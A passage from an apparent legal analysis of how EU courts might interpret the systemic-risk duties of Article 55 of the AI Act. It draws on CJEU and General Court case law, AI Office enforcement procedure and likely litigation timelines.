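Where the wording is unclear, judges turn to the Act's purpose. In Article 1(1), the legislature repeated the mixed aims of recital 1, which include the internal market and innovation as well as protection. Article 1(2) lists measures to support innovation among the Act's contents, and under recital 109 compliance should be proportionate to the type of provider. These provisions do not rank the aims, but because of them a judge who prefers the lighter of two possible duties can accurately say that this choice serves the Act's purpose.

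Providers also have rights under the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the freedom of scientific research (Article 13). In a dispute over Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider may be the only party in court whose own rights are at stake.

*Scarlet Extended* (C-70/10, 2011) shows how the freedom to conduct a business can limit measures that protect other interests. A Belgian society of authors wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. EU law allowed injunctions against intermediaries and aimed at a high level of protection for intellectual property. The Court nevertheless held that such a filter would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct its business and could also infringe its customers' rights. A model provider could cite this judgment against a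 demand such as permanent monitoring of every conversation with its model.

The judgment would help less against Article 55 itself. In *UPC Telekabel* (C-314/12, 2014), the Court accepted an order to block access to a pirate website, partly because the internet provider could choose its own method and avoid penalties by showing it had taken all reasonable measures. Article 55 gives AI providers a similar choice of method.

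Providers could also argue from the Act's treaty basis. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-376/98, 2000), the Court annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because the forerunner of Article 114 gave the legislature no general power to regulate the internal market. Judges prefer a reading that keeps a law valid, so a provider could ask them to read "significant impact on the Union market" as excluding harms that have little to do with trade. That might narrow the definition slightly, but it would not exclude catastrophes, because they disrupt markets too. The Court has also since upheld tobacco laws that protected health while removing obstacles to trade.

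### *Like Company v Google*

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice is about copyright law, and it shows how interpreting a law by its purpose can favour a developer. Like Company, which runs ad-funded Hungarian web portals, sued Google, claiming that Google had trained its Gemini models on the portals' articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) proposed answers in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026.

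Two of the questions concerned training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Advocate General considers both inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He still addressed training for completeness. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Szpunar interpreted this exception by its wording, context and purpose, the method used in *Merck*, and concluded that it generally permits developers to train language models on protected works.

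*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits on this permission. The developer must have lawful access to the works, which excludes pirate libraries, and must respect a rightholder's machine-readable objection, such as one in the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid.

Rightholders had a reasonable case for the opposite result. Courts normally read exceptions to copyright strictly, as the law firm Baciu Partners pointed out in Managing IP's *AI Chatbots and copyright*, and the legislature adopted the mining exception in 2019, before such chatbots were on sale. In *OT*, *SCHUFA* and *Russmedia*, reading exceptions strictly helped to widen companies' duties, whereas Szpunar's reading of the mining exception frees developers from having to ask permission. Recital 18 of the directive gives encouraging private-sector innovation as one reason for the exception, so Google,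 like the publishers, could argue from the legislature's purpose.

The opinion is less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Anyone may still repeat facts, but a provider can infringe the publisher's right if its chatbot gets around a paywall or a block on automated access, or if an answer copies an article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explained that the publisher's own example probably fails this test. A user had asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the chatbot described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention.

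Szpunar would also hold the provider responsible for copying that is inherent in its business model, or that it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent. The directive's article on press publishers contains no duty to take such measures, so a supporter of a broad reading of the AI Act could cite the same opinion.

The Court has not ruled. Its judges began to deliberate in November, and on 3 December 2026 Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, could report only Advocate General Szpunar's non-binding opinion. The judges may not decide the training questions, and Szpunar described some of his views on them as provisional. The European Copyright Society has urged the judges to be cautious, partly because the facts supplied by the Hungarian court are unclear. Szpunar also wrote the opinion in *Russmedia*, where the judges imposed duties that he had advised against.

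In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The opinion's balance between publishers and developers depends on the claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel doubts this, because a publisher that blocks Google's crawler may also disappear from Google's search results. Courts will face the same difficulty under the AI Act. Judges who weigh protection against innovation will need to know what a test costs and what it finds, and a provider that can prove this will have a stronger case than one that only quotes Article 1.

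### Choices reserved for delegated acts

The legislature sometimes leaves a question open on purpose and specifies who may settle it. It can do this by letting the Commission adopt delegated acts, which are general rules that supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act. An implementing act, by contrast, applies a law that is already complete, and Parliament cannot veto it. In September 2025, Meta and TikTok won two cases because the Commission had used implementing acts where it needed a delegated act.

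Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, in proportion to their average monthly users. The legislature required the Commission to set out the detailed method in a delegated act and then fix each company's fee in an implementing act. The Commission's delegated act of March 2023 contained a formula that used the number of users, but no method for counting them. Platforms counted in different ways, and some claimed confidentiality. So the Commission took figures from two analytics companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, applied one method to all the platforms, and annexed that method to each fee decision.

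In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own user figures to calculate the fee. The General Court of the European Union disagreed, finding a common method lawful and sensible because it treated the platforms equally. But the court ruled that the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act. Its reason, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, was that the user count was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee. By annexing the method to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided the required consultation of national experts and a possible objection from Parliament or the Council. In Meta's parallel case, eucrim reports that the judges also found a breach of institutional balance, meaning the division of powers between the EU's institutions.

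The victory was limited. The judges annulled the fee decisions but kept their effects for up to a year so that the Commission could redo them, and they found no error in the duty to pay, as Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported. The companies have kept litigating, and by March 2026 Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat had filed challenges to the fees, objecting among other things to the use of group-wide profits in the calculation, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

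The AI Act contains several similar delegations. The Commission needs a delegated act to change the computing threshold for systemic-risk models (Article 51(3)) or the designation criteria in Annex XIII (Article 52(4)). Article 53(5) also lets it adopt delegated acts on how providers measure certain quantities for their documentation, including training computation. Yet the Commission's July 2025 guidelines already explain which computation to count, such as that used to generate synthetic training data.

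If the Commission classified a model as just over 10²⁵ operations only because it had counted synthetic data, the provider could argue, as TikTok did, that the Commission had settled an essential element without the scrutiny the legislature prescribed. This argument would be weaker than TikTok's, because the Digital Services Act required a delegated act on the fee method, whereas Article 53(5) of the AI Act only permits one and is about documentation. The Commission also does not present its guidelines as binding. The provider might still win if the Commission had treated them as binding in practice.

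Providers can take a second point from the TikTok judgment. The General Court held that the number of users must mean the same thing throughout the Digital Services Act, because a legislature that wanted two meanings would have provided for them "in clear and precise terms". The AI Act likewise has one definition of a serious incident for both makers of high-risk systems and model providers. Judges may hesitate to stretch that definition to cover more failures of large models, because doing so would also extend the reporting duties of companies that make, for example, exam-marking software.

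The legislature let the Commission update which models fall within the systemic-risk class, but gave it no power to amend the definitions in Article 3 or add a duty to Article 55. Any common rules the Commission sets under Article 56(9) would have to stay within the duties as enacted. A provider can therefore argue that updating the duties is the legislature's job. This argument is strong against the Commission but weaker against the Court of Justice, because under *Denkavit italiana* a judge who includes a new kind of harm in "systemic risk" is only clarifying what the words already covered.

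### Limits within data protection law

Two months after its *Google Spain* judgment of May 2014, the Court decided *YS* (C-141/12). Three foreign nationals who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked for the internal note in which an official had analysed their case. Directive 95/46 gave them access to their personal data. The Court held that the facts about an applicant in the note were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. It relied on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check whether data about them are accurate and have mistakes corrected. An applicant cannot correct an official's legal reasoning in that way. Access to the analysis would instead have served openness in public administration, which was not an aim of the directive.

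*Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) reached the opposite result on similar facts. A trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam four times and wanted to see his marked script. The data protection authority told him that exam scripts were not generally personal data. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It relied on the words "any information" in the directive's definition and found that access would serve privacy, for example by revealing that somebody had mixed up two scripts. But it added that the right to correct data does not let a candidate rewrite wrong answers after the exam.

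*YS* will be useful to providers because the judges used the aim of a right to limit it. If the Commission demanded records that help neither to identify nor to mitigate systemic risks, for example for use in a competition inquiry, a provider could cite recital 114 and object that the demand falls outside the aim of the duty.

The Court paid closer attention to wording in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man was offended at being linked to a party he disliked and claimed €1,000. The GDPR grants compensation to anybody who has suffered damage as a result of an infringement. The Court held that a claimant must show damage and a causal link as well as an infringement, because the references to damage and causation would otherwise be redundant. A model provider can similarly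 argue that each element of the definition of systemic risk must have its own effect.

Strict reading can also work against companies, because judges who hold claimants to every word of a provision will not add words to help defendants. In the same judgment, the Court rejected the Austrian courts' requirement that harm reach a certain seriousness before they would award compensation, because the GDPR contains no such threshold.

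*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) also partly supported each side. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether the board owed them compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data, and argued that coded data always remain personal data.

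The Court rejected the claim that coded data are always personal. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying their authors. But the board held the key to the codes, so the judges assessed its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments, and it could not rely on Deloitte's ignorance. Applied to AI, this reasoning helps a developer that has released its model for anybody to download and cannot see what users do with it, but not one that runs the model on its own servers and keeps the logs.

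### Whether the outcomes follow a pattern

The Court may have reached these outcomes because it sides with vulnerable people, or because it reads a duty broadly when a narrow reading would leave a harm that no rule covers. Six of the cases allow a rough comparison.

| Case | What people wanted | What they had without it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* | Safeguards against a credit agency's score | A claim against a lender that generally could not explain the score | Broad |
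| *Nowak* | Access to a marked exam script | A challenge to the exam result | Broad |
| *YS* | Access to an official's legal analysis | Access to their own data, and an appeal against the decision | Narrow |
| *Österreichische Post* | Compensation without proof of damage | Complaints to the regulator, erasure, fines on the company | Narrow |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Notice that a consultancy would receive their comments | Little, if the board had no duty to tell them | Broad for the board, narrower for the recipient |
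| *Paul* | Damages from a state for poor bank supervision | Guaranteed compensation for deposits up to a limit | Narrow |

Vulnerability explains little about the outcomes of these cases. The foreign nationals waiting for residence permits in *YS* were at least as vulnerable as the trainee accountant in *Nowak*, yet they lost and he won. The existence of a gap in protection explains more, although *Nowak* fits poorly because the candidate had already been able to challenge his result. The Court distinguished the two cases by whether access would serve the purpose of data protection law or that of some other law. Six hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule, and judges have some freedom to decide what counts as a gap. Still, the comparison suggests asking whether a proposed reading of Article 55 serves the aim of identifying and mitigating systemic risks, and whether anybody else already has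 a duty to deal with the harm.

A broad reading makes more sense for a model that helps people make biological weapons, or that its developer can no longer control, because few other EU rules would make the developer look for such dangers before somebody gets hurt. A narrow reading would leave less of a gap in protection against a biased recruitment tool, because employers already have duties under equality and data protection law, and the makers of such tools will have more duties once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

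The legislature reasoned this way about platforms. Where a very large platform has built a model into its service, recital 118 presumes that the platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act (DSA) also satisfies the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The presumption appears only in a recital, so a company relying on it would have to explain why *Nilsson* does not apply.

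## The case that the Commission will settle the meaning before the courts do

On a third view, judges will choose between the broad and narrow readings too late to matter much, although the arguments for both readings assume that the choice will be theirs. By the time a case reaches them, the AI Office and a handful of providers will have worked out what the terms mean through guidelines, the Code of Practice and private talks. Judges will then be reluctant to disturb a working practice on a technical subject.

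### Dialogue, staff and procedure

The AI Office preferred "technical compliance dialogues" even before it had enforcement powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the Office described these talks in published answers to common questions as its primary tool since 2025, and said they would, if anything, intensify after August 2026. Outsiders do not see the results. If a provider and the AI Office agree that a certain kind of near miss needs no report, the agreement works much like a ruling for that company, but without published reasons.

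The Act also lets the Commission start a more formal dialogue with a provider before asking for access to a model or demanding corrective measures, as Christoph (2026) explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Competition law has a similar procedure, and the case law on it favours the third view. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), the diamond company De Beers had promised the Commission it would stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian producer, and Alrosa sued. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision to accept the promise, reasoning that a company offering commitments knowingly accepts that they may go further than anything the Commission could have ordered. An AI provider could likewise commit to testing for a risk that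 Article 55 may not cover, without a court having to decide whether it does.

Providers also have a practical reason to follow the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies can expect more requests for information.

The AI Office is short of people. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in May that resources were not keeping up with the office's tasks, and the office's evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. A team of 36 will probably prefer a settlement to a decision it would have to defend in court for years.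 *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, based on an internal document, that the Commission had also put off work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. If that delay leads to fewer designations, there will be fewer decisions to challenge.

But the same document gave priority to procedural rules, and the Commission adopted them in July 2026. They do not look like rules for an office that only wants to talk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026):

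- The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, including all the access that the provider's own employees have and more if the evaluation needs it, and can make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do.
- It can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.
- Before a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and can see the Commission's file only once it has received them.

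The AI Office still prefers dialogue, but it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, who represents providers of systemic-risk models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received extra questions about Article 55. If the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web is right, more than 30 providers received requests, and some of the questions were aimed at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

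### Who can go to court, and over what

The main route is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company has two months and ten days from notification to ask the General Court to annul an EU act. The act must have binding legal effects that change the company's legal position. A provider that receives a binding decision can always sue. Others normally have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which campaign groups rarely manage. Governments, the European Parliament and the Council do not have to show an interest of their own.

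A company that builds on somebody else's model has a slightly better chance than a campaign group of challenging a Commission decision to close proceedings. If the company's complaint led to the proceedings, the new procedural rules require the Commission to hear its views before it closes the case. In competition law, complainants with a similar role can usually challenge such a decision.

| What the Commission does | Can the provider sue? | What the judges could decide |
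|---|---|---|
| Designates a model, or rejects the argument that a capable model poses no systemic risk | Yes | What makes a model's risks systemic |
| Sends a request for information | Unclear | Whether the information is relevant to a duty under the Act |
| Orders access to a model, or interim measures | Yes | How far the Commission's powers extend |
| Demands mitigation, restriction or recall | Very probably | Whether the concern is about a systemic risk |
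| Imposes a fine | Yes | What the duty required, and the amount |
| Publishes guidelines or an assessment of a code | Probably not | Nothing, until the Commission acts on them |

A provider whose model qualifies through its capabilities has these duties by law, without any Commission decision. If the provider accepts that its model is in the class but disagrees about which risks to test for, it has nothing to ask the courts to annul until the Commission makes a demand.

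The AI Office's labelling makes it unclear whether its requests for information bind providers. It titled the August letters "Simple request for information", a term from competition law. There, a company that ignores a simple request risks no fine, so it can sue only over a request made by formal decision. But Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that does not comply with a request, so a provider can argue that even a simple request is binding.

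The July 2025 guidelines are harder to challenge in court. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19, 2021), French banks objected to guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, on designing and selling retail products. The Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could bring an action for annulment against them. It added that a national court could still ask it whether they were valid.

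The General Court was equally strict about binding effects in *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), decided on 8 July. The case arose under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that puts special duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The Commission had classified Apple's iMessage as a type of messaging service covered by the law, but decided after an investigation not to impose any duties on it. Apple still wanted the classification removed because regulators and competitors might rely on it. The judges refused to consider whether the classification was correct, because it did not change Apple's legal position. A provider that dislikes how the Commission counts training computation is in much the same situation until the Commission applies its method in a decision. Once it does, the judges will interpret the Act for themselves and can disregard the guidelines.

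A party already in court can also plead that a general rule is unlawful, under Article 277 of the same treaty. The rule must be the legal basis of the decision the party is challenging or have a direct legal connection with that decision. Apple also tried this in its action against its designation as a gatekeeper, arguing that the duty to make its iPhone operating system work with other companies' products violated its right to property. The EU General Court rejected the plea as inadmissible because the duty follows from the DMA itself and was not part of the reasoning for the designation. Apple could raise the argument against a later decision enforcing the duty. The court noted that a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to open a process that may lead to such a decision without a finding of infringement.

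By the same logic, a provider probably cannot use a dispute over classification to argue that Article 55 infringes its freedom to conduct a business. It would have to wait for an order or a fine, and the AI Act gives it no comparable right to ask for a ruling on what Article 55 requires.

The plea would be stronger against the new interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no express power to order them, so the Commission would be relying on its own implementing regulation. If the Commission blocked a release, the provider could argue that an implementing act cannot create such a power. TikTok won its fee case with a similar argument.

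The remaining route starts in a national court. Any national judge with a question of EU law can send a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance usually must. The parties can suggest a reference but cannot insist on one. Because the Commission alone supervises model providers, national judges will meet Article 55 mainly in private lawsuits, such as a claim by a consumer association or by a hospital that bought a faulty product. Providers cannot use this route if they missed the deadline for challenging a Commission decision directly. In *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (C-188/92, 1994), the Court did not let a company contest a Commission decision on state aid before a German court, because the company plainly could have challenged the decision directly and had not done so in time.

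### The first two references on the AI Act

The Court has so far received two references on the Act, both from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, and neither involves a model provider.

In C-806/24, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that an automated system had calculated the charges. The Bulgarian judge asked 17 questions in November 2024, according to Inside Global Tech, the blog of the law firm Covington. Several concern Article 86, which gives a person a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. The judge asked, for example, whether a court can order the company to hand over its algorithm and source code. The other questions are about consumer law and legal costs.

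C-245/25 arose from a dispute between two insurers in which the court's expert used software with elements of AI to prepare a report. The judge asked the Court of Justice ten questions, including whether such software is high-risk and how much the expert has to explain about how it works. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* suggested that the Court could borrow the test from *SCHUFA* and ask whether the judge "draws strongly on" the software's output. That would be a broad, purposive reading, because the Act's list of high-risk systems mentions tools that assist a judicial authority but not tools that assist an expert.

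The Court has apparently decided neither case. Inside Global Tech expected a judgment in the telecoms case by mid-2026, but both cases were still pending in late May. Smith (2026) wrote then, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither could succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least not yet. The judge sent both references before Article 86 applied, and one of the ten questions in the insurance case is whether a court may ask about a provision that does not yet apply. The Court may decline to answer, as Szpunar advised it to do with the hypothetical questions about training in *Like Company*.

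Even full answers would have almost no bearing on systemic risk, because Article 86 gives individuals rights against companies that use high-risk systems and does not concern model developers. At most, a judgment would show whether the Court treats the AI Act as a continuation of data protection law.

### How closely the judges check

The EU courts review some parts of a Commission decision more closely than others. They decide for themselves what a law means, and the Commission's opinion carries no special weight. Where the Commission has made a complex technical or economic assessment, they look only for a manifest error, but under *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) they still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports the conclusion. They also check the procedure and the reasons given. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives them unlimited jurisdiction over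 fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Suppose the Commission decides that a model gives amateurs serious help in making a pathogen. The judges will decide for themselves whether that kind of danger is a "systemic risk", since that is a question of law, but they will mostly defer to the Commission on the technical question of whether the test results prove the danger. Deference is most likely over a phrase such as "significant impact", whose legal meaning has to be applied to disputed data.

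The first challenges to gatekeeper designations under the DMA show how this works. The DMA resembles the AI Act in that it presumes a company above certain numerical thresholds is a gatekeeper, but lets the company argue that "exceptionally" it is not. On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated Apple, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and all three sued.

ByteDance argued that TikTok did not yet have an entrenched position in Europe. The General Court dismissed the action in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), holding that a company's arguments must call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi proposed keeping that standard on appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi would require "genuinely compelling" arguments but would oblige the Commission to open an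 investigation whenever a company presents them. The AI Act has no such investigation stage. If judges applied this standard to the AI Act, a provider would struggle to show that its very capable model poses no systemic risk.

Meta won half of its case in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (June 2026), but the General Court upheld the designation of Messenger. Meta had called Messenger merely Facebook's chat function, but it offered Messenger through separate apps and presented it to investors as a separate service.

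The EU General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace. The Commission had no direct count of the businesses selling there, so it counted "power sellers", users with at least 28 listings in a month, mostly in one category. Five weeks before the decision, Meta had capped users at 20 listings per category, which left no power sellers. The Commission disregarded the cap, holding that only the previous three financial years mattered. The court found this wrong in law, because that period applies to the numerical thresholds and not to what kind of service Marketplace is. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026) also calls the Commission's reasons for disregarding the cap "hypothetical and incomplete".

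AI providers will find the Marketplace ruling useful because they constantly change their models and safeguards. If a provider added a filter against questions about pathogens a month before the Commission designated its model, the Commission would have to explain concretely why the risk remained. The evaluation unit's 36 people may struggle to keep such an analysis up to date.

Apple also lost its remaining argument, that its five app stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions were separate services. The judges interpreted the definition of an app store for themselves and agreed with the Commission that it did not depend on the device. They also held that an annex has the same legal value as the rest of a regulation and can clarify the regulation's definitions. The Commission could rely on that holding when it uses the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model.

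These judgments give little support to the idea that courts will defer to the Commission on what a definition means. The judges mostly agreed with the Commission, but only after interpreting the law themselves, and they annulled the Marketplace designation partly because the Commission had misread the law. The third view's argument about delay is much stronger.

### How long a ruling would take

The Commission designated Amazon's store as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 25 April 2023. The General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge on 19 November 2025, about 31 months later. If the Commission took its first contested decision on a systemic-risk model on 1 July 2027, the General Court would, at the same pace, rule at the end of January 2030.

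The loser can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. ByteDance lost in July 2024 and appealed. The Grand Chamber, a formation of 15 judges for important cases, heard the appeal in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status*. The Advocate General's opinion followed in October, 27 months after the first judgment. The Court usually rules a few months after the opinion, so the table uses 30 months for an appeal. An ordinary appeal may well be faster.

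| If the case moves like | Months from decision to first judgment | First judgment | Judgment on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (expedited) | 10 | May 2028 | Late 2030 |
| Amazon | 31 | January 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Meta | 33 | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2032 |
| Apple | 34 | May 2030 | Late 2032 |

Mid-2027 is a reasonable guess for an access order or a designation, but a fine would probably come later. The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A preliminary reference avoids the appeal stage, but someone must first bring a suitable case, and the Bulgarian telecoms case has already taken two years.

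Suing does not suspend the decision. A company can ask for interim relief, but it must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance asked for it, and the General Court's president refused in February 2024. A provider would therefore have to comply with the Commission's reading for roughly two and a half years before learning whether that reading was right, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times.

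A late judgment can still matter. The Commission dropped the Marketplace designation in April 2025, after Meta made further changes, but the EU General Court still ruled on it more than a year later. Withdrawing a decision only affects the future, while annulling it also removes its past effects and may support a claim for damages.

### Why companies may sue anyway

Supporters of the other two views can reply that large technology companies take expensive disputes with the Commission to court. Amazon, ByteDance, Meta and Apple all challenged their designations. X is contesting its €120 million fine, and the United States government has announced it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

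Companies even litigate over information requests. Meta challenged the Commission's 2020 competition requests for internal documents containing certain search terms. SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026) reports that Meta lost in the General Court and that an Advocate General proposed dismissing its appeals in early 2026. After six years, the litigation had not narrowed the Commission's power to request information, but it shows that a company can contest a request long before any fine.

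A provider is more likely to contest a duty that is expensive to meet. Suppose a lawsuit costs €5 million and the provider thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning. The Commission wants a testing programme that would cost €20 million a year and continue for ten years after the judgment. Suing would save the provider an average of €60 million before legal costs, so it sues. If the programme cost €1 million a year, the average saving would be €3 million, less than the lawsuit would cost, and the provider would comply. It might still accept the expensive programme to protect its relations with the AI Office, or contest the cheaper one if it expected other regulators to copy the demand.

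The prospect of a judgment also affects the private talks. A provider's lawyers will not concede a duty they think the General Court would strike down, and the AI Office has little reason to insist on a reading it expects the court to reject. Both sides will therefore argue from *SCHUFA*, *Nilsson* and the gatekeeper cases well before anybody files a claim. The prospect of a judgment matters less where the provider has most to lose from delay. A company that wants to release a model next month may accept a doubtful demand because a favourable judgment in 2030 would do little to help it.

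Cases under other laws may also provide guidance earlier. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI therefore has duties about "systemic risks" under the DSA, which the courts have already begun to interpret. A dispute over those duties could produce a judgment before any case on Article 55 does.

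Commitments can also be challenged, despite *Alrosa*. In *Groupe Canal +* (C-132/19 P, 2020), the film studio Paramount had promised the Commission it would stop enforcing certain territorial restrictions in its broadcasting licences. The Court of Justice annulled the decision that made this promise binding, because the decision disregarded the contractual rights of the French broadcaster Canal+. If an AI provider settled with the Commission by withdrawing functions that its business customers had paid for, one of those customers could bring a similar case.

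## What makes a risk "systemic"

The EU courts' first rulings on "systemic risk" concern the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under that law, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Amazon accepted that its store had that many users, but argued that the threshold was unlawful for marketplaces because they do not cause systemic risks and the duties would burden its business for no benefit.

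### Amazon's argument from banking

Amazon borrowed its idea of systemic risk from finance. Banks depend on each other, so the failure of one can bring down others. Marketplaces do not depend on each other in this way, so Amazon concluded that they form no system and cannot pose systemic risks.

The General Court (2025) rejected this argument in one paragraph of *Amazon EU v Commission* (T-367/23). It held that the DSA addresses risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not marketplaces depend on each other. It based this reading on the preamble, where the legislature explained that a platform's risks may have a disproportionate impact once its users reach a tenth of the population.

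Amazon also argued that the adverts and reviews in a shop are mostly about products, so they hardly threaten elections or public health. The judges pointed to Amazon's own advertising terms, which prohibited political and discriminatory content. Even if Amazon had checked its store effectively so far, that did not help its case, because a store of that size could still expose many people to illegal content later. AI providers publish documents about the dangers they guard against. The Commission could cite such a document as evidence that the danger exists, and the provider would struggle to rebut this by saying that its safeguards have worked so far.

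The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own stock alongside other companies' goods, had lost a similar case eleven weeks earlier (T-348/23, 2025). Zalando wanted the Commission to count only the roughly 30 million users it attributed to the other companies, not all 83 million. The General Court let the Commission count all of them because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own offers. The court added that a marketplace of this size can bring dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population.

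The two judgments settle less than their wording suggests. Amazon challenged the law itself, so the judges asked only whether the legislature had made a manifest error in thinking that large marketplaces could cause systemic risks. They did not have to decide how serious a particular risk must be, or how much Amazon had to do about it. Scholars already disagree about the ruling's reach. In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) replied to the DSA Observatory, which had criticised his account of systemic risk in its commentary on the judgment. Amazon has appealed, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, and Zalando has also announced an appeal.

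### What the AI Act adds

A court cannot simply apply the meaning of "systemic risk" from *Amazon* to the AI Act, because the AI Act defines the term and the Digital Services Act, the law at issue in *Amazon*, does not.

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "systemic risk" | No definition; Article 34(1) lists four groups of risks | Definition in Article 3(65); examples only in recital 110 |
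| Who has the duties | Platforms and search engines with 45 million users, once the Commission designates them | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, or of models the Commission designates |
| Ways out | Having fewer users | Showing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk |
| Link to advanced technology | None | Risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" |
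| Effect on the market | Not required | "Significant impact on the Union market" |
| How the harm spreads | Among a platform's users | From the model into products built on it |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares the AI Act with the older Digital Services Act (DSA) and concludes that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent at scale. The DSA covers that harm, but the AI Act may not, because image models far less capable than the most advanced ones can produce such images too.

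*Amazon* is most useful for interpreting the words "society as a whole", which Article 3(65) lists among the protected interests. If the Court of Justice upholds the judgment, a provider will find it hard to argue that a risk must threaten an interlocking system to count as systemic. But the AI Act, unlike the DSA, also requires that the risk can spread "across the value chain". A little of Amazon's argument therefore still applies, because this requirement depends on a connection between one model and many products.

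The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million EU users is a poor test of whether an AI model poses a systemic risk. A platform's harm grows with its audience, but a model with only a thousand users could help one of them start an epidemic.

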